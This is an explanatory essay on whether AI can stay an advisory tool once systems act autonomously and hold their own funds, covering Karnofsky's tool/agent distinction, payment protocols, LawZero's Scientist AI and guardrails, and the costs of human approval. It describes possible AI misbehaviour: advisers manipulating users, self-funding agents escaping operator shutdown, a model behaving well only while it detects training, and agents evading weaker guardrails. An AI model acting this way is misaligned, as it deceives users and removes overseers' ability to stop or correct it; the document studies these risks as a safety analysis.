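# Can AI Stay a Controlled Tool Once AI Systems Act on Their Own and Hold Their Own Resources?

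## Tools, agents, and what it means for an AI to hold resources

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that gives answers, plans or limited help while a human makes the decisions and takes or approves the actions. Examples include a route planner and a program that reads an X-ray and reports its findings to a doctor. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Since the early 2010s, some writers on the dangers of advanced AI have proposed that developers build it as a tool, so that a person can review a mistaken or harmful plan before anyone acts on it.

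The proposal assumes that an AI's output affects the world only through a person, and usually that someone else pays to run the AI. Both assumptions have weakened. Companies now sell AI systems that book, buy and write software with little supervision, and a few experimenters have given AI systems digital wallets to pay their own running costs. The operator of an AI system is the person or organisation that runs it, pays for it and is responsible for it. Legal and economic writing uses the term "principal". An operator can ordinarily stop a system by no longer paying for it. If the system pays its own costs, the operator loses this means of control, and either someone else gains it or no one has it.

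### Karnofsky's distinction

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI tools from AI agents. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument.

In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from an existing set of data D, which action A would score highest on some measure P. The tool then shows the user, in a form they can follow, what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well. The agent carries A out. They differ only in this last step, and a programmer who can separate it from the calculation in the code can build either one.

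Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, pick another or ignore them all. LessWrong's *Tool AI* entry notes that the program plots the route but does not drive the user. Some software can run as either a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which Karnofsky counted as "agent mode", but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with their scores. He thought the tool version far safer, since a program that only reports scores has no reason to trick anyone.

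Even Karnofsky's original definition let people move the line between tool and agent gradually. A tool in his sense treats its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it displays a recommendation to get more, along with the reasons. But he allowed a tool a few pre-approved ways of fetching data, and he expected programmers to remove particular human checks once experience had shown that the steps being checked worked.

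Human control over a tool AI also depends heavily on how the tool presents its plans. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, observed that a very capable system would seldom propose anything as legible as "cure all diseases". Its plan would look more like a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund and commands to type, and the user could judge it only through the tool's own summary. A user who approves a plan he cannot understand has only limited control over the decision.

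Karnofsky wrote before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, but they fit his scheme quite well. A language model by itself produces text, and developers turn it into an agent by writing code around it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks the resulting systems by how much the model's output controls, and the same model could be used at any level. At the lowest level, the code simply prints the output, and a human controls everything that follows. At successively higher levels, the output determines which branch of a program runs, which function it calls and with what inputs, and whether it takes another step or stops. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper lists only the system as being in control.

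### Acting, pursuing a goal, and controlling money

People tend to use "autonomous" for three different properties: acting without approval, pursuing a goal over time, and controlling resources. Products often combine all three, but they do not have to.

Autonomy in the strict sense is the degree to which a system acts without a human approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set this degree deliberately, whatever the system's abilities. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it does so all day in the background, unsupervised. Feng and colleagues grade agents by what they leave for the user to do, on five levels from directing all the work to reading the logs and being ready to shut the agent off. *Defining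 AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, still includes those five levels.

A self-driving car acts without approval and has no money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate a Waymo car high on autonomy because it chooses routes and handles obstacles on its own, though it may ask for human help in unusual situations. A passenger sets its goal, which lasts as long as the trip. The company pays for the electricity and keeps the fare.

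A chatbot can have a persistent goal while lacking the other two properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of the stand-alone version of ChatGPT-3.5, which could handle fairly complicated requests but could take no action online. It could affect the world only through the person reading its replies. If a similar chatbot with added memory coached a student for an exam over six months, its replies would serve one aim throughout, but it still could not order a textbook.

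An auction bot can spend money but has hardly any goal. Its owner names an item and a maximum price, the bot bids in the closing seconds, and the job is over. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, from the payments company Worldline, gives a similar example of software that buys a pair of limited-edition trainers the moment they go on sale, provided the price is under €250. A few lines of ordinary code could do either job.

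A system that controls money can do at least one thing without approval, because paying is itself an action, but the car shows that a system can take plenty of unapproved actions without money. Existing frameworks also give resources little separate attention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can change their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They consider money under efficacy, where they contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. But money can also keep an AI system running, since somebody has to pay for its computing power. A system with a lasting goal and its own funds could keep pursuing that goal after its operator had lost interest, so the combination deserves separate treatment.

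### Three senses of holding resources

An AI can "have money" in ways that differ a good deal in what they permit.

The most common arrangement is delegated spending. The AI may spend its operator's money within set limits, and the operator can withdraw that permission, much as a company can cancel an employee's company card. The auction bot is an example, as are the shopping assistants that payment firms are now preparing for.

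An AI has factual control of funds when it can move the money and nobody else can stop it, regardless of who legally owns it. Cryptocurrency made this possible in practice. A cryptographic wallet stores a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers of a digital currency, so anyone who has the key can move the money.

An AI with a banking login has much weaker control over the money than an AI with a private key has over a digital asset. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published guidance for courts on this kind of control in March 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the reasoning in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets*. A bank balance is a debt the bank owes the customer, and deleting the ledger entry does not cancel the debt. A private key lets its holder move the asset itself, whatever a court decides, much as a person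 holding a gold coin can walk off with it.

Even an AI that holds a key may not have control. According to JD Supra's *Law Commission’s final report on digital assets*, the Law Commission of England and Wales counts as control the ability to let others in or keep them out, and to put the thing to use. If the operator has kept a copy of the key, the AI cannot keep the operator out. Some wallets need signatures from several keyholders, so an AI with one of two required keys cannot move anything alone. For exclusive control, the AI would need a key that no human can read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design that starts from existing technology, describes an agent that runs inside a sealed section of a processor, where it generates its key and signs payments, so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract the key or sign in its place.

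The remaining sense is legal ownership, where the law recognises the AI itself as the owner. Control does not establish ownership, since a thief who copies a private key controls the coins but does not own them. UKJT's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* treats the two as distinct, studying control in order to help courts identify the owner. Writing about AI agents often conflates them. *The Agent Economy* (2026), for instance, proposes agents with their own wallets as participants "capable of owning assets". A wallet lets an agent make payments, but the law determines whether anyone must respect its title to the money.

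### One travel assistant, four arrangements

Suppose someone asks an AI travel assistant for help flying from London to Lisbon. The assistant could handle the same request under different arrangements.

*The assistant suggests a flight.* It compares fares, shows the best three and stops. Like Google Maps, it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. The traveller can stop it by doing nothing, because no ticket exists until she buys one. The company that runs the assistant can also switch it off, and the assistant has no funds to keep running elsewhere.

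*The assistant books after approval.* It fills in the passenger details, selects the fare and asks the traveller for approval. By Karnofsky's strict definition, it is already more than a tool because it carries out the booking, but a human still approves the action. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which sets out the AP2 technical standard for purchases by AI agents, describes a "Human Present" mode for this case. The traveller sees the finished purchase and signs for it on a screen that must run on conventional, predictable code without a language model, because the standard treats the agent as a potential attacker. She can stop the booking by refusing to sign, but this safeguard depends on her attention. Feng and colleagues warn that people can start approving actions without checking them, and they judge an agent that can earn revenue after one simple click from a user to be about as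 risky as one that needs no click.

*The assistant books within a budget.* When Google announced AP2 in September 2025, agents still left the last step of a purchase to the user, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Google's example of what should come next was a traveller who gives an agent only dates, a place and a budget. In the standard's "Human Not Present" mode, a form of delegated spending, she signs a set of constraints beforehand, such as Lisbon, the second week of May, at most £200. The assistant then assembles a purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant and the provider of her payment details each check their part of the purchase against what she signed. Anyone doing those checks can stop a £900 ticket, but a £190 ticket with a six-hour wait in Frankfurt will go through, and she will find out afterwards. She can prevent further purchases by cancelling the card or letting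 the permission lapse, and the standard recommends setting the permission to expire as soon as the task allows. The operator has more control, because an agent that depends on a sponsor's accounts and computing power stops when the sponsor revokes the credentials or ends the process, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They consider most of today's agents dependent in this way.

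*The assistant pays from money it earned itself.* It sells itineraries to other travellers and collects the fees in a wallet whose key is stored in sealed hardware. It rents its own servers and buys the Lisbon ticket from its balance, perhaps as part of a package it resells. If its earnings cover its running costs and it controls the spending, it is a self-funding agent. The traveller can decline the package, but she has no budget to withdraw, and the operator, if there still is one, cannot empty the wallet.

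Other parties can still intervene. The company that hosts the assistant can shut down the machine, which Qu and colleagues note would disable this kind of agent however much money it has. (They reserve the term "self-sovereign" for an agent that could also move or copy itself to new machines and adapt without human help.) The airline can refuse the sale. If the balance is in a stablecoin, a digital currency that an issuer ties to a currency like the dollar, the issuer may be able to freeze it. The assistant can also run out of money, though Hu and Fangting add that on a public blockchain anyone can revive such an agent by topping up its wallet, even decades later.

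If the assistant's fees went into an account that its operator could close, it would still be spending delegated money, even though it had earned that money itself. The situation changes when neither the people the assistant serves nor the people who launched it can stop it. The remaining power to stop it then belongs to hosting companies, currency issuers and airlines, which may never have heard of the assistant and have no particular reason to watch it.

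### What it would mean for tool designs to survive

People who disagree about whether tool AI has a future are sometimes answering different questions.

Whether AI can stay a controlled tool involves three questions. The first is whether people will still choose tools. That depends on customers and developers, and on how much speed and convenience they lose when a human has to approve actions. The second is whether a tool design will still constrain the system built to it. A system meant only to advise might still control what happens by slanting its advice or exploiting a flaw in the software around it, and sales figures would not show this. The third is whether tools will still protect people when other systems are autonomous. A bank's fraud detector could stay strictly advisory and never overstep, and the bank could still lose its customers' money to someone else's agent.

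An answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others. A design could keep an AI fully under control and still find no buyers. It could also work and sell well, yet leave its users vulnerable to people who bought other systems.

The distinction matters most when an AI has its own money. A pure tool's last step is to display a result, so it holds no resources and has no card, account or key. An AI that holds money is therefore often evidence that somebody abandoned the tool design, but little evidence of whether that design would have worked. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024 in which AI agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund their operation and produce successor agents. The wallets were part of the design, so the experiment is evidence about what people will choose to build.

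If an AI system obtained a means of acting or paying that its developers had not given it, that would be evidence that a tool design had failed to constrain it. An intermediate case would be an agent with a budget that moved its operator's money to a wallet the operator could not reach. That would show that a spending limit had failed, but the system had already stopped being a pure tool when it received the budget.

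## The case for keeping AI a tool

The argument for tool AI rests on four premises:

1. People can get most of the benefit of AI without letting AI systems act on their own.
2. A system that only informs people has no drive of its own to affect the world.
3. People reject harmful plans before anyone carries them out.
4. The system stays dependent on its operator, who can switch it off or stop paying for it.

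The premise about dependence is hardest to defend when an AI can earn money. The other three premises can fail even for an AI with no money.

### How much of the benefit requires autonomy

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, thinks people might lose surprisingly little by building only tools. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), he notes that some of the most capable AI systems are narrow ones that recognise speech, play games or make scientific predictions. He argues that better tools would greatly speed up the work of biologists and chemists in medicine without replacing them.

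Scientific research is a hard case for this view, because experiments involve acting on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving that part to people. The AI keeps a set of theories that fit the existing data, gives each a probability, and suggests the experiments that would do most to tell them apart. People run the experiments and add the results to the data. Suppose two theories of how a drug works are equally probable. The AI would recommend an experiment for which they predict opposite results, because a clean result would decide between them and give the researchers one bit of information. An experiment for which both theories predict the same result would not help the researchers choose. The AI can make this recommendation without a laboratory or a budget.

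Some of AI's benefits do depend on it acting on its own, though. A driverless car has to steer itself, and no driver could approve each correction that an anti-skid system makes. Aguirre can accept these cases because he lets systems act on their own if they are narrow enough. This limits the premise to the claim that people can do without AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, which is easier to defend than the claim that they can do without autonomous action altogether.

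Relying on human researchers may also be slower. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and that this is a real loss. He answers that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until advanced AI is safe, whereas they may be unable to recover from a mistake made in haste. His "almost everyone" leaves out those who die before the cures arrive, and the argument holds only if nobody else builds the dangerous systems during the wait. It also depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. A chance that high could justify a long delay, but a chance of one in a million probably could not.

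### Whether an adviser would try to influence people

Whether a program that can only display text tends to push its readers in some direction depends on how its developers trained it.

LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is co-president and scientific director. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem by describing a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to predict Brazil's results. He can forecast a loss and then play badly to make it happen. An AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might similarly make them more accurate by making the world more predictable.

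Today's chatbots have a more ordinary version of this problem. Developers train them first to continue human-written text, then to give answers that human raters approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating human text can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that training on approval rewards a model for its effect on the rater. One familiar result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it only displays its answers.

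Developers can avoid at least some of this by choosing carefully what they optimise. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on advanced AI, K. Eric Drexler (2019) distinguishes optimising advice from optimising it to be accepted. Consider an AI that advises a patient on whether to have surgery or take medication. One design scores each possible message by how well the patient will probably do after reading it, and picks the message that maximises E[outcome | message]. A frightening exaggeration might score highest if it gets her to agree to the surgery. Another design estimates how she would do with surgery and with medication, E[outcome | action], and reports both estimates. Her likelihood of agreeing does not enter that calculation.

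A system can give good advice without any pressure to manipulate if its developers train it that way, but they may not want to. Drexler warns that competition may favour AI systems with "perversely appealing messages", and Aguirre lists personalised persuasion among the main threats from AI tools themselves.

### Whether people can judge a plan they cannot follow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued in a 2012 reply to Karnofsky that human approval gives little protection when the human cannot follow the plan. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, a biologist could not tell from the sequence whether the protein would even fold into the right shape. Armstrong's example of a plan of emails and typed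 commands raises the same difficulty.

Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans people can understand would only move the problem, because the system must still choose among many possible explanations. If it picks the explanation that leads to the best outcome, it may pick one that is motivating but false. If it picks the one that lets the user predict most accurately what will happen, other things go wrong, as in an example he adapted from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system tells him that he will die soon and cannot avoid it. He kills himself in despair, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. The patient made the decision himself, but the system's choice of what to tell him determined the outcome.

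It also matters which options the tool presents. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scored every possible action, and Yudkowsky objected that no planner can do this for a hard problem. Even Google Maps does not examine every route. A planner examines only some of the possibilities, so the options that reach the user depend partly on its search method, and she never sees the ones it skipped.

People can often test an AI's result without following the reasoning behind it. For example, a laboratory can make a protein that an AI designed and measure its shape. Testing works much less well for a plan whose harm appears only after people have carried it out at full scale, such as a change to a country's banking rules.

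Drexler would also divide the work, arguing that design and planning tasks break down into subtasks, that human oversight adds value to the product, and that AI systems can help people criticise and monitor the results. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful plan, and a user who relies on an AI critic has to trust the critic. Human approval therefore works best where people can test results easily and undo mistakes. Elsewhere it needs additional safeguards, which the more developed proposals for tool AI are meant to provide.

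### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler meant his model, Comprehensive AI Services, partly as a forecast of where AI was heading and partly as advice. In this model, developers automate one human task after another until AI services cover practically everything, including the development of new services. Together the services have general intelligence and can produce whatever service people need, but no single program has to be generally intelligent. Agents are one type of product, but progress in AI does not depend on them.

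Drexler's examples of safe services include language translation. A translation system could become far better than any human translator and know a great deal about the world, and its job would still end with the translated text. Larger projects could combine several services. For a new bridge, one service might propose designs, another calculate loads and a third estimate costs, while engineers chose among the results. None of these services would have the goal of getting the bridge built, so none would have a reason to mislead the planning office. Drexler adds that separate services can compete and check one another's work.

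Somebody could connect the services into an agent. Drexler acknowledges that the services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could empower bad actors, and he calls for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in such a system. Part of his reply is that by the time dangerous agents appeared, people would probably already have extremely capable services and could use some of them for defence.

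The model has become less accurate as a description since 2019. Developers have built broad abilities into single language models, so often only a set of permissions now limits what a service can do, and a developer can change those permissions without retraining anything.

### Avoiding one combination of abilities

Aguirre judges a system by whether it combines autonomy, generality and high capability. He is least worried about systems with only one of these properties. An auction bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but weak and passive, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he thinks managing them requires major efforts. He wants nobody to build systems with all three, at least for now. His definition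 of "tool" is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes some software that acts without approval.

When a system does act on its own, Aguirre asks for a guarantee that limits what it can do, consisting of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures like the mean time between failures. Suppose a developer claims that a purchasing agent will exceed its budget less than once in ten million transactions, and supports this with 10,000 faultless test purchases. An agent that failed once in 20,000 transactions would pass the same test about 60% of the time. The developer would need far more testing or a different kind of reason to believe the claim.

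Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can guarantee human control of AI. In formal verification, a programmer states a property exactly, for example that a human can shut the program down, and proves that the code has it. In 2025 he considered this feasible for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend it to much longer programs and perhaps to AI models themselves. However, proof is little help with properties that nobody can state exactly. Shutdown may be simple enough to state, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every possible case.

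Even Aguirre's answer to whether people can manage tool AI is "a clear...maybe". He limited his cautious optimism to systems about as powerful as the best at the time, and developers have since built more powerful ones.

Aguirre contributed to a scenario of a tool-based future from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology. The scenario explores whether powerful systems with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario in 2025, using expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. The thirteen contributors included the economist Anton Korinek and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though the institute cautioned that the scenario was not anyone's official position.

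According to the scenario report, nearly all the experts interviewed for it preferred this kind of future, "at least for the near term". A reader of the announcement found this surprising, because only one of 39 people in his own online survey had voted for banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that the interviewees had seen tool AI as "mostly interim", a way to keep the option of AGI open while society prepared for it, and that they might have answered differently if asked about making tool AI permanent. The views of a small group of invited experts are weak evidence of expert opinion in general, especially when the group includes a leading advocate of the idea. But the case for tool AI as an interim measure is easier to defend, because its premises have to hold only until people find a safe way to build something more autonomous.

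### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

Karnofsky's tool searches for the action with the highest score and then displays it. Bengio and colleagues propose a different design, Scientist AI, which would estimate how probable statements are and would search for actions only if somebody added that function. Its two main parts are a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

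Developers would first rewrite the training data so that most text becomes a record of who said what. If someone wrote that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035, the system would learn as a fact only that the person wrote this, and would have to estimate whether the claim is true. LawZero treats only direct measurements, the results of running code, and proven mathematics as plain fact.

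The world model then weighs possible theories by Bayes' rule. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T).

P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data. The prior, P(T), is higher for simpler theories, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior.

When a user asks how probable an answer Y is, given a question X, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights:

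P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

Suppose two theories about a new industrial process fit the data equally well, but one takes two more bits to state. The simpler theory gets a weight of 80% and the longer one 20%. The chance of a toxic leak is 1% under the simpler theory and 40% under the longer one. The machine would report 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%, or 8.8%. A system that used only the simpler theory would report 1%, and the plant's managers might never learn of the danger.

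No computer could go through all possible theories, so a neural network would have to approximate this average. In the 2026 version, this network is called the Predictor, and a second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, somewhat like the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system can show them to the user. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. But Bengio and colleagues had cautioned in 2025 that the quick estimates would generally remain hard to interpret, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to say how she did it.

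### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, the ways a system can act on the world. They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities.

A goal here means a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it favours winning. A program that sorts images into categories has no goal if it only learns to match the probabilities in its data, but it acquires a preference if its developer gives errors in one category double weight.

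To keep the Predictor from developing goals, developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. LawZero calls this consequence-invariance. The footballer gains by throwing the match because someone later compares his forecast with the result, but the Predictor's training would include no such comparison. The system would also start afresh with each query, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next. The data and the prior together determine a single correct probability for each properly posed question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects.

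Real training is never perfect, and the 2026 paper addresses the risk that it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group the possible Predictors by how far each falls short of the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is probably small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

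This has the form of guarantee Aguirre wants, but it yields a number only if someone can estimate C and R for a real system. Most disagreement will probably be about C. The proof assumes that training does not greatly concentrate on dangerous Predictors, and a critic who expects training to produce hidden goals would reject that assumption.

### Vetting another AI's actions

Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build powerful agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch when a safety rule forbids disrupting essential services. The guardrail would consider the plausible interpretations of the rule, including what might count as "essential". It would estimate the probability that the patch violates at least one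 of them, and block the patch if that probability exceeded a set threshold. An agent that found a loophole in one interpretation would still have to satisfy the others.

The 2026 version also compares acting with doing nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

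With a guardrail like this, people define what counts as harm and set the threshold, but they no longer review each plan, so safety depends much more on the quality of the guardrail's estimates. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get around it. Whoever builds the most capable agent would therefore need an equally capable Scientist AI at about the same time.

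### How agency could return

The most direct way for AI to stop being a tool is for a user to turn it into an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a program that repeatedly asks a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the results into the next question. The Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would pursue a goal and keep track of its situation. An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, concludes that the safety argument covers the Scientist AI only while nobody adds such a program, and that preventing this is a matter of governance. Bengio and colleagues largely agree. They say technical solutions alone cannot remove these risks and call for laws and treaties as well.

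Agency could also arise unintentionally, through self-fulfilling predictions. If a trusted system forecasts a bank run, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true, but a forecast of calm might also have come true. The system would then in effect be choosing between outcomes. The proposed remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This removes the choice, though the answer may be less useful to someone who intends to publish the forecast.

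Questions with contradictory assumptions create a similar risk. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) divided by P(X), which becomes zero divided by zero if X is impossible. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so a hidden process in the network could choose answers to influence people. The designers would have the guardrail reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely improbable.

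They also consider whether one of the system's own theories could contain a hidden agenda. The preference for simplicity makes this less likely. A theory that needed ten extra bits for its agenda would start with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have, and any loss of accuracy would reduce that weight further. This argument is reassuring only if the agenda doesn't help the theory explain the data, and they say the threat needs more research.

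### What LawZero has built and measured

LawZero's main result by late 2026 is theoretical. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, the safety case it published on 2 July 2026, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The paper states what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The safety argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

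LawZero says in *Your AI sounds confident* that it is already developing the model. On 27 July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, which it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

LawZero has also tested whether existing language models can detect interference with their internal activity. In an experiment described on its research page, researchers switched off some of the activity in Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, or added random noise to it, while the models processed a particular sentence. Developers sometimes do the first during training and the second when a model is in use. All the models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and after seeing examples they could also learn to tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers suggest that a model might be able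 to detect in this way that it is being trained. That would matter for safety testing, because a model that can recognise training might behave well only while it lasts. The experiment did not involve a Scientist AI, so it does not show whether that design would work as intended.

LawZero is also working on turning the design into agents. Its current research directions include "agentic extensions," which the July safety case does not cover.

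## Why tools get turned into agents

Whether people will keep choosing tool designs depends on what they give up by doing so. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that they lose business and get less intelligent systems. An agent is faster and cheaper because it does not have to wait for a person. It also learns better because it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. The economic argument is much easier to check against what has happened since than the argument about intelligence.

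### The person as the slowest step

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a firm's human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, improving the program could at most double the firm's trading speed, while a competitor without an overseer would not have this limit.

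The incentive to remove the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose a program takes 30 seconds to draft a reply to a customer and an employee takes another 30 seconds to approve it. A program ten times faster cuts the total from 60 seconds to 33. Another tenfold speedup cuts it only to 30.3 seconds, but removing the employee would then make the process about a hundred times faster.

People can also add errors. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Chess is an unusually clear case because every game has a result, so a team can soon find out that its human is losing it points. A hospital that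 stopped having doctors review an AI's diagnoses might take years to learn whether that was a mistake.

Gwern also thinks that customers usually want something done for them, and that advice is a substitute. Someone who opens Google Maps, for example, wants to be at her destination, preferably without driving. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure towards them would remain. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could have many people checking its trades and stay profitable.

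### What approval costs in time and attention

Having a person approve each of an agent's actions quickly takes a lot of time. If an office agent takes 500 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take more than four hours of her day.

| Actions a day | Share reviewed | Time per review | Human time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All | 30 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |
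| 5,000 | All | 30 seconds | 41 hours 40 minutes |
| 5,000 | All | 3 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 500 | 1 in 20 | 30 seconds | 12.5 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1 in 20 | 30 seconds | 2 hours 5 minutes |

If the agent's work grows tenfold, the office needs more than five full-time reviewers, or its one reviewer must decide on each action in three seconds. Reviewing 1 action in 20 at random makes the workload manageable again, but any given harmful action then has a 95% chance of going ahead unseen. The other 19 actions run without anyone's approval, so the system is now acting as an agent that a person occasionally checks.

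These figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a dangerous action will stop it. The AI company Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve its actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and that partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary ones awaiting approval. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

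The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its checker worked. Still, real users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but a rate that high suggests that users seldom read them carefully.

Nearly all of the employee's 500 daily reviews would come after the fiftieth, so at the testers' rates, her four hours of work would stop roughly one dangerous action in 20. If she reviewed a random 1 in 20 actions instead, she would stay fresher but stop fewer than one dangerous action in 100, because she would never see most of them.

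She would do better to spend the same four hours on the 25 most consequential actions, at ten minutes each. People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety. But somebody has to pick out the 25 actions, and at this scale it will usually be another AI system.

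### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern's capability argument would matter even if human review took no time or money. A system learns more from the same effort when it can choose what to look at next. A medical trial that stops once the result is clear can need only a fraction of the patients in a fixed-size trial. Attention mechanisms in neural networks concentrate computation on the most relevant parts of the input, and they have greatly improved translation and image recognition.

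Adapting to results along the way can save a great deal of work. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. They know that the highest dose works, and that every dose above the lowest effective one does too. They would need 1,023 tests if they had to fix them all in advance, but only ten if they could choose each test after seeing the last result, because they could start in the middle and rule out half the remaining doses each time.

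Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so having more options cannot make it worse. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof does not show how much more capable the best agent is, if at all, and it does not cover safety.

However, many of the choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. A chatbot is still a tool even if its network pays more attention to one word than another. The search for the right dose needs a choice after every result, but a person could approve all ten tests in five minutes. Bengio's Scientist AI would leave such decisions to researchers.

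The capability argument therefore counts against tools mainly where learning requires many quick actions in the outside world. A programming agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. A person could approve each attempt, but that would slow the work to her pace. In such cases, a tool is less capable largely because of the same delay that Gwern describes in his economic argument.

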